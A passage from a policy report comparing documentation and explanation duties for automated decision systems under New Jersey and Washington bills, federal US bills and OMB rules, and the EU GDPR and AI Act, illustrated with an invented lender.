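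| After the assessment | Address the results within a reasonable time | Record any bias or security threat, and any measures taken |
| Who receives it | Nobody; the company may publish it | The state's consumer affairs director; the company may publish it |
| Time for the regulator to act | Two years | One year |
| Enforcement | FTC, or a state attorney general in federal court | State attorney general in federal court, plus the Consumer Fraud Act |

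The New Jersey bill's thresholds match those of the federal bill, as summarized in the law firm Jones Day's *Proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act Targets Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). New Jersey's bill was stricter in requiring companies to file their assessments with a regulator, but weaker in omitting the federal duty to fix the problems they found. Under the federal bill, the invented lender would have had to address its gap between ZIP codes, but the FTC would have learned of the gap only by asking.

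Several of A5430's oddities make sense when compared with the federal bill it was based on. The federal bill asked for a description of the system, "its design, its training, data, and its purpose", probably meaning "training data" without the comma. A5430 changed this to "its design, decision training, data collection, and purpose". "Decision training" is not an established term, and a company could have taken it to mean either training the model or training staff to use it. California's AB 2269 adopted the second meaning.

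New Jersey's drafters introduced errors into the federal bill's high-risk test by changing two verbs. The federal bill covered a system that, "taking into account" the novelty of its technology, poses a significant risk. New Jersey's bill used "takes into account", which, read literally, means that the system itself considers the novelty of its technology. The drafters also changed a risk "of resulting in" unfair decisions to "results in". On one reading, a system would have counted as high-risk under that line only after it had treated people unfairly.

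The "or" missing from New Jersey's list of covered businesses probably has a similar cause. In the federal bill it came at the end of the test for controlled companies, so New Jersey's drafters removed it when they cut that test. Without the test, a large company could also have avoided the bill's requirements by putting its scoring model in a small subsidiary that met none of the remaining tests.

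A5430 kept the federal bill's threshold of a million people but counted only people in New Jersey, where a million is about 11% of residents. The federal bill counted consumers anywhere in the country, where a million is about 0.3% of the population. A company with records on 20 million Americans could easily have fallen below the New Jersey threshold.

The most serious copying mistake in A5430 was sending the state attorney general to federal court. That works in a federal bill because federal courts hear cases under federal law. A5430 would have been state law, and a state legislature cannot give federal courts the power to hear a case. Federal courts also hear some disputes between citizens of different states, but a state does not count as a citizen for that purpose. A federal judge would therefore probably have dismissed the suit, and New Jersey's Attorney General would have had to sue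 in state court under the Consumer Fraud Act.

A5430's condition for suing was also faulty. The federal bill let an attorney general sue on a reasonable belief that a violation was harming residents. A5430 required the director to reach that conclusion "after reviewing the impact assessments" that the company had submitted, so the director would have had nothing to review if the company submitted none.

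The 2019 federal bill went no further than A5430 did. The House version died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB2231* (2019).

### The federal bill after 2019

Wyden, Booker and Clarke introduced another, much longer version of the bill in February 2022. They dropped the five high-risk tests and the separate data protection assessment, and tied the duties to "critical decisions". They also added reports to the FTC, a public database and money for staff. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) kept that design. It defines a critical decision as one that significantly affects a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, work, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing or legal services. The FTC could add comparable services by rule.

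The limit to critical decisions answers Joshua New's complaint about the clothing retailer, since arranging a shop floor is not a critical decision. But the new definition makes the complaint about calculators harder to answer, because it covers any system that "uses computation" to produce a basis for a decision and excludes only background services such as web hosting and data storage. A loan officer's calculator at a large lender would meet it. The FTC was to issue guidelines on which systems companies should assess first, and those might have given calculators the lowest priority.

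Unlike A5430, the 2023 text also deals with software that a company buys. A company that makes critical decisions is covered if it has over $50 million in receipts, is worth over $250 million, or uses data on more than a million people, households or devices for these systems. A vendor is covered if it has over $5 million in receipts or is worth over $25 million, and it expects such a company to use its product. Large customers must disclose their covered status to their vendors, since a small vendor might otherwise not know that it has duties of its own.

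The current Senate bill, S. 2164, repeats most of this wording. Clarke's House bill, H.R. 5511, has similar aims but applies to "covered algorithms", which PolicySoup's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) describes as machine learning, AI and similar systems. A short program of hand-written rules may not qualify. According to PolicyRisk's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, the House bill has the same $50 million and $250 million thresholds and creates a public database.

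### Three layers of documentation in the 2025 bill

Under the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, the company keeps the full impact assessment, the FTC gets a summary report, and the public sees a small part of the summary in a searchable repository.

| Subject | Full assessment | Summary report to the FTC | Public repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Responsible teams | Name, website and contact | Name and website |
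| The decision and the system's purpose | Purpose, benefits and need | Detailed description of the decision; purpose | The decision and its category |
| How the company decided before | Old process and its known harms | No | No |
| People consulted | Who, when and on what terms; advice taken or rejected, with reasons | Who, and any legal agreements with them | No |
| Privacy and security | Tests of both; how long the company keeps data | No | No |
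| Performance | Metrics, results in testing and in real use, comparison of the two | Same | Types of metric, without results |
| Differences between groups | By race, sex, age, disability and other traits, with the method | The evaluation | No |
| Limits on use | Whether the system needs any | Those the company has stated publicly | Uses it has publicly prohibited |
| Data | Source, date, consent, alternatives, quality, how representative it is | Source, date, reasons for use, alternatives | Sources, where possible |
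| People's rights | Notice, opt-out, explanations, complaints and their outcomes | Ways to contest or opt out; who else gets the results | Link to instructions for contesting |
| Harms | Likely harms, steps taken, harms left alone and why | Likely harms and steps taken | No |
| History | Dates of tests and launches | No | No |
| Staff training | Training on known harms from similar systems | No | No |
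| Possible improvements | Tools, data or standards that would help | Those the company chooses to share | No |
| Requirements the company could not meet | Each one, with the reason | Same | No |

The FTC could add to either document. Companies would have to meet the requirements only "to the extent possible", but under the last row, a company that skips a comparison between groups would have to explain to the FTC why it did. A company that reports no bias would also have to describe how it checked, which A5430 did not require.

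The invented lender's full assessment would contain nearly everything an outsider would want to know. It would show how old the training loans were and how well they represented current borrowers. The loan officers' earlier refusal rate would fit naturally in the section on the old process. The bill also suggests using ZIP codes to estimate race when a company lacks that data. Lenders would need some such method because federal credit rules generally stop them from asking personal loan applicants about race.

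The FTC would see the dates, the test results and the gap between ZIP codes. It would not automatically see the loan officers' rate, so the model might look worse than it should. It also would not see why the lender had decided to accept a harm it had found. The bill explicitly does not require a company to hand over the full assessment, though the FTC could probably still demand one in an investigation under its existing powers.

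The public repository is the weakest layer of disclosure. An applicant could look up the lender, see that it uses software to decide on personal loans, and follow a link to contest a refusal. She would learn that the lender measures how well the model predicts late payment, but she would not see the results or the gap between ZIP codes. It is hard to justify omitting the results on grounds of trade secrecy, since an error rate reveals almost nothing about how a model works. The FTC would also publish a yearly report on trends in the summaries, but it would contain only anonymized lessons and combined statistics.

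### When the reports would be due, and who would read them

A company would send the FTC a summary report before putting a new system into use and every year afterward. It would keep the full assessment for three years after it stopped using the system. These requirements would take years to begin. If Congress had passed the bill to take effect on January 1, 2027, the FTC would have had until January 2029 to write the rules, and the rules would not have applied until two years after that. The public might not have had access to the repository, which the FTC would update every three months, until the end of June 2031. The first yearly report could have come as late as January 2032. Companies would probably have replaced many of today's models before anyone reported on them.

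The federal bill, S. 2164, would provide staff to read the filings. The FTC would have to hire at least 50 people for a new Bureau of Technology within two years and could add 25 to its enforcement division, while Colorado budgeted for four-tenths of one employee. The federal staff would cover the whole country, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money, but a team of that size could compare hundreds of filings from the same industry and ask why one lender's refusal rates differed so much from the others'.

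The federal bill would also require companies to try to reduce any serious harm they found, keeping a duty that New Jersey dropped. A violation would count as breaking an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, and penalties can exceed $50,000 for each knowing violation. State attorneys general could also sue, in federal court or any other court with jurisdiction. The bill does not give individuals a right to sue.

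Neither 2025 bill has left committee. S. 2164 has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since June 25, 2025, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). It has eight sponsors, all Democrats, while the 2023 bill started with twelve Senate sponsors. H.R. 5511 has 31 sponsors, also all Democrats, and LegiScan lists no action after its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on September 19, 2025. Both bills lapse if they are not enacted before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

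### What federal agencies publish about their own systems

The Algorithmic Accountability Act has never covered government. Federal agencies follow separate rules, which began with President Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020. The order required them to list their uses of AI every year and publish the lists, except for classified and sensitive uses, most research, and AI built into ordinary products such as word processors. Congress made an inventory a statutory requirement two years later.

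The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the details of federal agencies' AI inventories, most recently in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. Agencies send OMB their inventories at least once a year and post a public version, although the Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses. Each entry follows a standard form that includes the system's purpose, outputs and stage of development. For "high-impact" systems, agencies also report on safeguards, such as whether they have tested the system and whether people can appeal.

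A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to important services. Before using one, an agency has to test it and write an impact assessment that covers:

- the purpose and expected benefit
- the quality of the data and whether it suits the task
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
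- the costs
- when the agency will reassess the system
- the findings of a reviewer inside the agency who did not work on it
- a signed acceptance of the remaining risk

Federal agencies had until April 2026 to make existing systems comply or stop using them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement with a written explanation.

Washington's HB 1655 was a bill for the same kind of user, so the two compare directly.

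| | Washington HB 1655, as introduced | Federal agencies under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any computerized data analysis behind a government decision | AI only, with the main duties limited to high-impact uses |
| Testing before use | Not required | Required |
| Who approves | An outside official, the state's privacy officer | The agency itself |
| Public comment | At least 30 days on each report | No fixed period |
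| What the public can read | The whole report | An inventory entry, and summaries of waivers |
| Appeal to a human | Yes | Yes, where appropriate |

The federal assessment is better because it rests on tests and includes a second opinion, but the public can read it only if the agency chooses to publish it. Under Washington State's bill, a disability group could have read the whole report and objected before the agency started using the system. Federal agencies also judge their own work, and an internal reviewer is less likely than an outside official to stop a project that the agency's leaders want.

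OMB's definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. HourSet, the invented home care program, follows only such rules and would have needed a report in Washington State. A federal agency could leave the same program, or a fraud detector built like Michigan's, out of its inventory. The federal rules would not have applied to Michigan's agency anyway, because they bind federal agencies, not state agencies that run federally funded programs.

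### Would federal law displace the state laws?

Congress can override state law on a subject, which lawyers call preemption, but no version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act would do this. S. 2164 expressly leaves state, tribal and local laws in force, and the 2019 federal bill did the same for state law. If Congress and New Jersey had both passed their 2019 bills, a company could have used one four-part assessment for both.

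President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, takes the opposite line. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) complains of "50 different regulatory regimes" and singles out Colorado's 2024 law. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works through federal agencies:

- The Attorney General sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
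- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, including any that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in breach of the Constitution.
- States on the list lose some leftover federal broadband money, and agencies consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
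- The FTC explains when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

The second and fourth steps are the most relevant to documentation. The order also directs White House advisers to draft a preemption bill that spares state laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI. That bill would therefore leave a law like Washington's HB 1655 in place, but not one like Colorado's. The exception applies only to the proposed legislation, so the task force could still sue over a law on government systems.

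The FCC is an unlikely body to set such a standard, since its field is communications. A week after the order, California's attorney general joined 23 others in opposing any FCC attempt to preempt state AI laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. The FTC argued that companies may deceive consumers if they distort a system's output for undisclosed ideological ends. It said that a law like Colorado's appears to coerce companies into such distortion and is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC (2026) replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law and had not shown how complying with a state law deceives anyone.

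EPIC has the stronger argument, at least on documentation. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law and does not bind a court. The FTC's theory also depends on a state forcing a company to change what its software produces. A duty to describe the training data, or to tell a refused applicant which credit bureau supplied her file, does not change that output. Colorado had also replaced the law in question seven weeks earlier with one that consists mainly of such duties. The theory is stronger against a duty to prevent unequal results, which might lead a company to adjust a model's scores.

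Congress has considered narrower measures. In March 2026, the White House sent it a legislative framework that called for a single national standard. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). They then introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which concerns catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for those risks. States could still regulate deployers and users, and set rules for their own purchases.

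On that description, the FRONTIER Act would not affect the notices that Colorado requires from lenders or employers. Its effect on the five items that Colorado requires from developers is less clear. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of whether the protection for other state laws would hold if courts read "developer" broadly. Colorado's requirement would probably survive, because the summary limits the ban to catastrophic risk, which has little to do with a list of a hiring tool's known limitations. The bill's wording would need to be as clear as the summary to remove the doubt.

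As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state laws on automated decisions, and no court has accepted the administration's arguments against them, in xAI's suit against Colorado or elsewhere. States have largely continued to regulate AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly passing rules despite the administration's order.

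Democrats will take control of the House in January. In a summary released on November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones standing, according to Broadband Breakfast. That would be hard to apply to documentation requirements. Colorado's 2026 law gives a refused applicant more information than A5430 would have but gives the regulator less, so someone would have to decide which is more protective. Trahan also sponsors H.R. 5511, which would leave every state law in place. She and the other sponsors will have to reintroduce both bills in the new Congress.

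## How do the state requirements compare with EU law?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has required companies to write an assessment similar to the one in New Jersey's A5430 since May 25, 2018, a year before that bill was introduced. The GDPR covers businesses and public agencies of every size that handle personal data, so it includes much of what A5430 would have required of large companies and Washington's HB 1655 would have required of government. The EU's later AI Act requires far more documentation for high-risk systems, but in July 2026 the EU postponed most of those requirements to December 2027.

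### The source of New Jersey's list

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Three cases always count:

- a systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, if it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health, religion or criminal convictions
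- systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area on a large scale

New Jersey's tests for a high-risk system include versions of all three, which its drafters took from the federal bill. They garbled the wording about "novelty" and "nature, scope, context", which also goes back to Article 35. The bill's examples of what a system might predict are work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, behavior, location and movements. These match the GDPR's definition of profiling, except that they omit "reliability". Credit scores mainly measure reliability, but "economic situation" would have covered lenders anyway.

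The test for public places changed more, from the scale of the monitoring in the GDPR to the size of the place in A5430. A company with cameras in 500 small bus shelters monitors public areas on a large scale, but it could have argued under A5430 that none of the shelters was a large place.

The contents of the two assessments also match closely. The left column follows the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of Article 35.

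| GDPR assessment | New Jersey's impact assessment, as introduced |
|---|---|
| Systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes | Detailed description of the system, its design, training, data and purpose |
| Whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purposes | Cost-benefit analysis in light of the system's purpose |
| Risks to people's rights and freedoms | Risks to privacy and security, and of inaccurate, unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions |
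| Measures to address the risks, including safeguards and security | Measures to minimize the risks, including technological and physical safeguards |

The second row probably explains why New Jersey's cost-benefit analysis contained no sums of money. In 2017, EU data protection authorities listed points much like its five factors, including data minimization and storage time, as signs that a use of data is necessary and proportionate. The American drafters seem to have kept the European checklist under the more familiar name of cost-benefit analysis.

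New Jersey's 2019 bill suited decision software better than Article 35 of the GDPR in one respect, because it specifically mentioned training data, accuracy and bias, and Article 35 does not. Discrimination is a risk to people's rights, but a lender can write a GDPR assessment that discusses it in general terms and contains no refusal rates.

The GDPR also requires less disclosure of the assessment. A company has to consult the data protection authority before processing the data only if a high risk remains after its safeguards, a rule that New Jersey's A3283 later adopted. Otherwise the authority sees the assessment only if it asks, and the company doesn't have to publish it. A5430 would have required companies to send every assessment to the state. But a European company that skips its assessment risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared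 with $10,000 for a first offense in New Jersey.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

A5430 did not require any disclosure to the people affected by automated decisions, but the GDPR does. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people when it makes automated decisions about them, and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people request the same information later, and the company must normally answer within a month. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorized by law. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, people can still have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

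EU guidance sets a modest requirement for explaining the "logic" of a decision. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a company should find simple ways to give the reasons for the decision or the criteria behind it, such as which characteristics it considered, where the information came from and why it was relevant. The company does not have to show its code.

These rights had a large gap, because only decisions made by software alone clearly fall under the duty to explain. A credit bureau could argue that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The bank could explain its own cut-off but did not know how the bureau had produced the number.

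The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in the SCHUFA case on December 7, 2023. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly described its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges reasoned that if producing a score did not count as a decision, nobody would owe the applicant a usable explanation.

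A5430 left this problem unsolved. Under Colorado's 2026 law, the applicant gets her answer from the lender, not the vendor. Under SCHUFA, she can go directly to the company that calculated the score, which is quicker and makes it less likely that information will be lost along the way. But she must first show that the lender relied heavily on the score, and the Court set no percentage or other fixed test for this. Colorado's standard is lower, because the software's output only has to be more than a trivial factor.

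### What the explanation must contain

On February 27, 2025, the Court addressed what the explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found her credit inadequate. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and years of litigation followed over how much it had to tell her.

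The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that a company might instead show how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

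This is probably the most useful kind of answer for someone refused a loan. The invented lender, which refuses everyone who scores below 40, could tell the applicant who scored 35 that without the missed payment on her record she would have scored 44, and a loan officer would have considered her application. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, she would know that correcting the record is worth the trouble. An applicant from one of the four districts with high refusal rates might learn that the same file with a different address would have scored 41. None of the notices in the American laws would clearly tell her this. But the lender chooses which changes to report, and it might well report missed payments rather than addresses.

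Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court rejected Austria's approach, which as a rule excluded access where it would endanger a business secret. A company that believes an answer would reveal a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person can see.

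This arrangement is better than Colorado's, where the developer makes the first decision about what is secret, because it protects genuine secrets without letting the company judge its own claim. But rulings take time, and a borrower who needs a car this month will not wait for one. An authority with many such files will also need staff who understand scoring models.

The GDPR applies regardless of the technology, so it would cover hand-written rules like Michigan's. If a European agency used a system like MiDAS, a claimant it accused could ask how it had used her data, and an honest answer would include the averaging of her wages. EU countries can restrict this right by law for purposes such as social security, so claimants in some countries might not get an answer. The agency would also have to assess the system before using it and give claimants a way to challenge its findings.

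The case of HourSet, the invented home care program, is less certain because a caseworker confirms each result. If she accepts nearly every figure, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the program is making the decision. HourSet's use of health data would probably require an assessment either way.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would, among other things, make it easier to rely on the contract exception for automated decisions. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to *AI Act*, a lawyer's survey of the EU's digital reforms (Kowalski, 2026).

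### The AI Act's technical documentation

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, with its duties starting in stages. It treats a system as high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and eligibility for public benefits. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Kowalski, human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list. An employer therefore could not avoid the high-risk category by having a recruiter glance at the results, although that would probably be enough to avoid Illinois's reporting law. A developer can claim an exception for minor tasks, such as a narrow procedural step, but not for a system that profiles people, as credit scoring systems always do.

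The Act's "provider" corresponds to this report's "developer", but the term also covers a company that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name without ever selling it. The invented lender almost certainly needs no technical documentation for its home-made model in Colorado, but in the EU it would be both developer and deployer and would have to produce both sets of documents.

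The longest of these documents is the technical documentation. The European Union's *Annex IV* lists nine parts:

- a general description, with the system's purpose, version and instructions for use
- how the developer built it, including its logic, assumptions, training data and tests
- its limits, with expected accuracy overall and for particular groups, and foreseeable sources of harm or discrimination
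- why the chosen performance measures suit the system
- how the developer manages risks
- relevant changes over the system's life
- the technical standards it follows
- the developer's signed declaration that the system complies with the law
- a plan for monitoring it after launch

The second part alone is more demanding than New Jersey's whole assessment. The developer must explain what the system is meant to optimize and how much the different parameters matter, and must describe where the training data came from and how it was selected, labeled and cleaned. Test reports must be dated and signed by the people responsible. The measures used must cover "potentially discriminatory impacts", so a developer that had never looked for bias could not comply by writing that it had found none.

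Annex IV's requirement to report accuracy by group is useful, but the results are easy to misread. A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still refuse loans to one far more often, because more people in that group fall behind on loans or because the model penalizes their address. An investigator would also need the refusal rates, which belong under discriminatory impacts, but Annex IV does not explicitly list them.

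National authorities are the main readers of the documentation, and the public never sees most of it. For a licensed lender, the authority will usually be the country's financial regulator. The developer of a credit or hiring tool certifies its own compliance, so no outsider has to read the documentation before launch. The developer must keep it for ten years in case an authority asks for it. An amendment in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets small and mid-sized companies use a simpler form.

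### Instructions for the deployer

Article 13 requires instructions that let a deployer interpret a system's output and use it properly. The instructions must include the developer's identity and the system's purpose, accuracy and known or foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, they must include its performance for particular groups and information about the training data. They also cover practical matters such as the system's expected lifetime, its maintenance and how to keep its logs, according to the text published by DATUREX.

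Colorado's five items cover similar topics less precisely. A Colorado vendor has to disclose the limitations it knows about, while a European vendor has to state a level of accuracy, which requires measuring it. A small bank comparing two scoring products could therefore learn more from their European instructions, even before signing a contract, if both developers describe accuracy in the same way. The common technical standards that would encourage them to do so are late, which is one reason for the postponement.

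### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The European Union's *Article 27* also requires some deployers to write an assessment separate from the developer's file. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary employer that buys a hiring tool.

The assessment describes:

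- how the deployer will use the system in its own procedures
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it handles complaints

The Article 27 assessment is closer to Washington's accountability report than to New Jersey's assessment because it concerns the setting in which an organization uses the software. It requires no test, and the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar use or on one by the developer. The deployer must update the assessment if something changes. The European Commission's *Article 27* page adds that the deployer must notify the authority of the results and submit a completed template. Washington's privacy officer could have refused approval, but the authority cannot, and there is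 no public comment period.

A lender will often have to write a GDPR assessment for the same model. The 2026 amendment lets it refer to that document or copy the relevant parts instead of writing the same material again. This is sensible if someone checks that the older document covers the new questions. For example, a GDPR assessment about keeping loan files secure will be little help in explaining which applicants are refused.

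### The public register

The text in Blue Note Logic's *Article 49 Registration* requires the developer of a high-risk system to register itself and the system in an EU database before the system goes on the market or into service. Most of the fields will be public, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act registration obligations* (2025). They include the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, and, for credit and hiring systems, the instructions for use.

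In the EU's public database, a journalist could read the accuracy figures that a developer gives its customers, whereas the public repository in the 2025 federal bill would show only what kinds of measure a company uses. Public agencies that deploy high-risk systems must also register and include summaries of their assessments, but private deployers don't have to. Entries for uses in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

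The 2026 amendment made one part of the register less informative. A developer that claims its system performs only a minor task within a use on the high-risk list still has to register the system and name the exception, but no longer has to publish a short summary of its reasons. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) presents this as a way to cut costs and notes that authorities can still request the full reasoning. The saving must be tiny, because the developer still has to write that reasoning down. Outsiders will have much less information for checking whether a company has wrongly claimed the exception for its hiring tool.

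### Article 86 and the human in the middle

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives individuals the right to an explanation from the deployer of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the deployer must answer, using information in the developer's instructions.

This right fills a gap that SCHUFA left. It applies to a decision based on the system's output, even if a person made the final choice. Under Article 86, an applicant who scored 42 and was then refused by a loan officer would not need to show that software alone had decided, which might be hard to prove.

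Article 86 requires that the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect and that the affected person consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. EPIC and its partners wanted Colorado to define an adverse outcome by what the affected person considers adverse. Article 86 partly does this, but its requirement of a significant effect would probably still exclude a borrower whose only complaint is that she had hoped for a slightly lower rate.

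### The dates after the postponement

The rules for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2, 2026. The amendment, in force since July 27, moved that date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including credit, hiring and public benefits. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules apply from August 2, 2028. The preamble attributes the delay mainly to technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that would supervise companies not being ready on time. Final guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due by the end of 2026, according to Kowalski.

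| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR assessment | Company or agency using the data | Its own staff; the data protection authority in some cases | May 25, 2018 |
| GDPR notice and explanation | Same | Affected person | May 25, 2018 |
| Technical documentation | Developer | National authority | December 2, 2027 |
| Instructions for use | Developer | Deployer; the public, for most uses | December 2, 2027 |
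| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and certain private deployers | National authority | December 2, 2027 |
| Register entry | Developer; public agencies for their own use | Public, with exceptions | In practice, December 2, 2027 |
| Explanation under Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | In practice, December 2, 2027 |

The last two rows need the words "in practice" because the amendment did not change their dates. It postponed only the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set the main duties for them. Registration and the right to an explanation are in other sections, so both have formally applied since August 2, 2026. But both depend on a system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so it is hard to see how anyone could enforce either requirement before then.

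A transitional rule may matter more than the postponement. The Act will cover a system already in use on December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if the design doesn't change, but systems meant for private companies have no such deadline. Developers may therefore never write the technical documentation for an old credit model that isn't significantly redesigned. New Jersey's bill would have covered existing models, although it left the timing to a state official.

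### The lender's file in the EU

Suppose the invented lender expands to the EU with the same kind of model, using postal codes instead of ZIP codes. It finds the same gap, refusing 30% of applicants in four districts and 18% elsewhere. If it starts using the model in 2026, only the GDPR applies. Its assessment must describe how it uses applicants' income, debts, payment records, job history and addresses, and explain why it needs each one. The postal code would be the hardest to justify. The lender must also explain refusals to applicants who ask, but it need not give the authority the two refusal rates unless the authority requests the file or a high risk remains.

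If it starts in 2028, the AI Act applies too, and its file becomes much fuller than New Jersey's amended version. It would contain:

- the 80,000 loans, their origin and the years they cover
- the model's logic, its five inputs and how much each one matters
- signed test reports, including the gap between districts
- accuracy for particular groups of borrowers
- the removal of the postal code, recorded as a change to the system
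- a plan for checking performance after launch

The first item would let an economist see the model's weakness in a recession, which New Jersey's committee version would have hidden. Article 4a, added in 2026, would also let the lender test for racial bias more directly than American credit rules generally allow. Under that article, a company may use sensitive data to find and correct bias if other data would not be enough, but it must restrict access to the data and delete it afterward.

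Fewer provisions were unique to New Jersey's bill. The state would have received every assessment as soon as the lender finished it, including a separate record of any bias the lender found and what it did about it. A European authority gets the rights assessment automatically but has to ask for the tests. New Jersey's director could also have demanded a new assessment of an old model at any time and required the lender to consult an outside auditor, which the AI Act does not require for credit.

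The transitional rule could discourage this lender from removing the postal code from its model. If the model went into service in 2026 and the lender removed the postal code in 2028, that might count as a significant change in design and make the whole AI Act apply. Keeping the postal code would avoid the paperwork. Discrimination law and the GDPR would still give the lender good reasons to remove it, but a documentation rule should not create more work for a lender that makes its model fairer.

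The possible fines are far larger than New Jersey's. Article 99 of the AI Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of the Act's documentation duties. Deployers who ignore the instructions for use face the same maximum, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 13 transparency high risk AI*. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and mid-sized ones. The lender, with receipts of $60 million and fewer than 750 employees, would face the lower maximum, about $1.8 million. The Act's list of these fines does not mention the rights assessment or Article 86, so penalties for ignoring those will depend on each country's law. The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a violation, including distress, so a refused applicant could claim without proving the financial loss that New Jersey's Consumer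 Fraud Act requires.

### The five approaches side by side

| Law or bill | Main contents | Who reads it | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey A5430 (2019), as amended; not passed | Best practices, costs and benefits, risks, safeguards; record of any bias | State consumer affairs director | Before using a new system; existing ones as often as the director decides | Up to $10,000 for a first offense, then up to $20,000 |
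| Washington HB 1655 (2019), as introduced; not passed | Abilities, data, purpose, policies, effects on civil rights, costs; notice to people affected | Privacy officer and public; people affected | Before use, after at least 30 days of public comment | Court order against the agency; no damages |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Uses, kinds of training data, known limits, instructions; notices and explanations | Deployers get the documentation; affected people get the notices | From January 1, 2027; explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision | Attorney general enforces, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
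| Federal S. 2164 (2025); in committee | Tests, data sources, differences between groups, harms, the earlier process | FTC gets a summary; public gets a small part of it | Before using a new system and every year, starting about four years after enactment | Can exceed $50,000 for each knowing violation |
| EU: GDPR | Use of data, necessity, risks, safeguards; explanation of automated decisions | Data protection authority in some cases; affected person gets the explanation | Since May 2018; assessment before use, explanation normally within a month of a request | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for the assessment, €20 million or 4% for the explanation; compensation |
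| EU: AI Act | Logic, training data, signed tests, accuracy by group; instructions; effects on rights; explanation | Authorities, deployers, public register, affected person | From December 2, 2027, for new or significantly changed systems in the listed uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most duties |

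## Do disclosure duties produce useful information?

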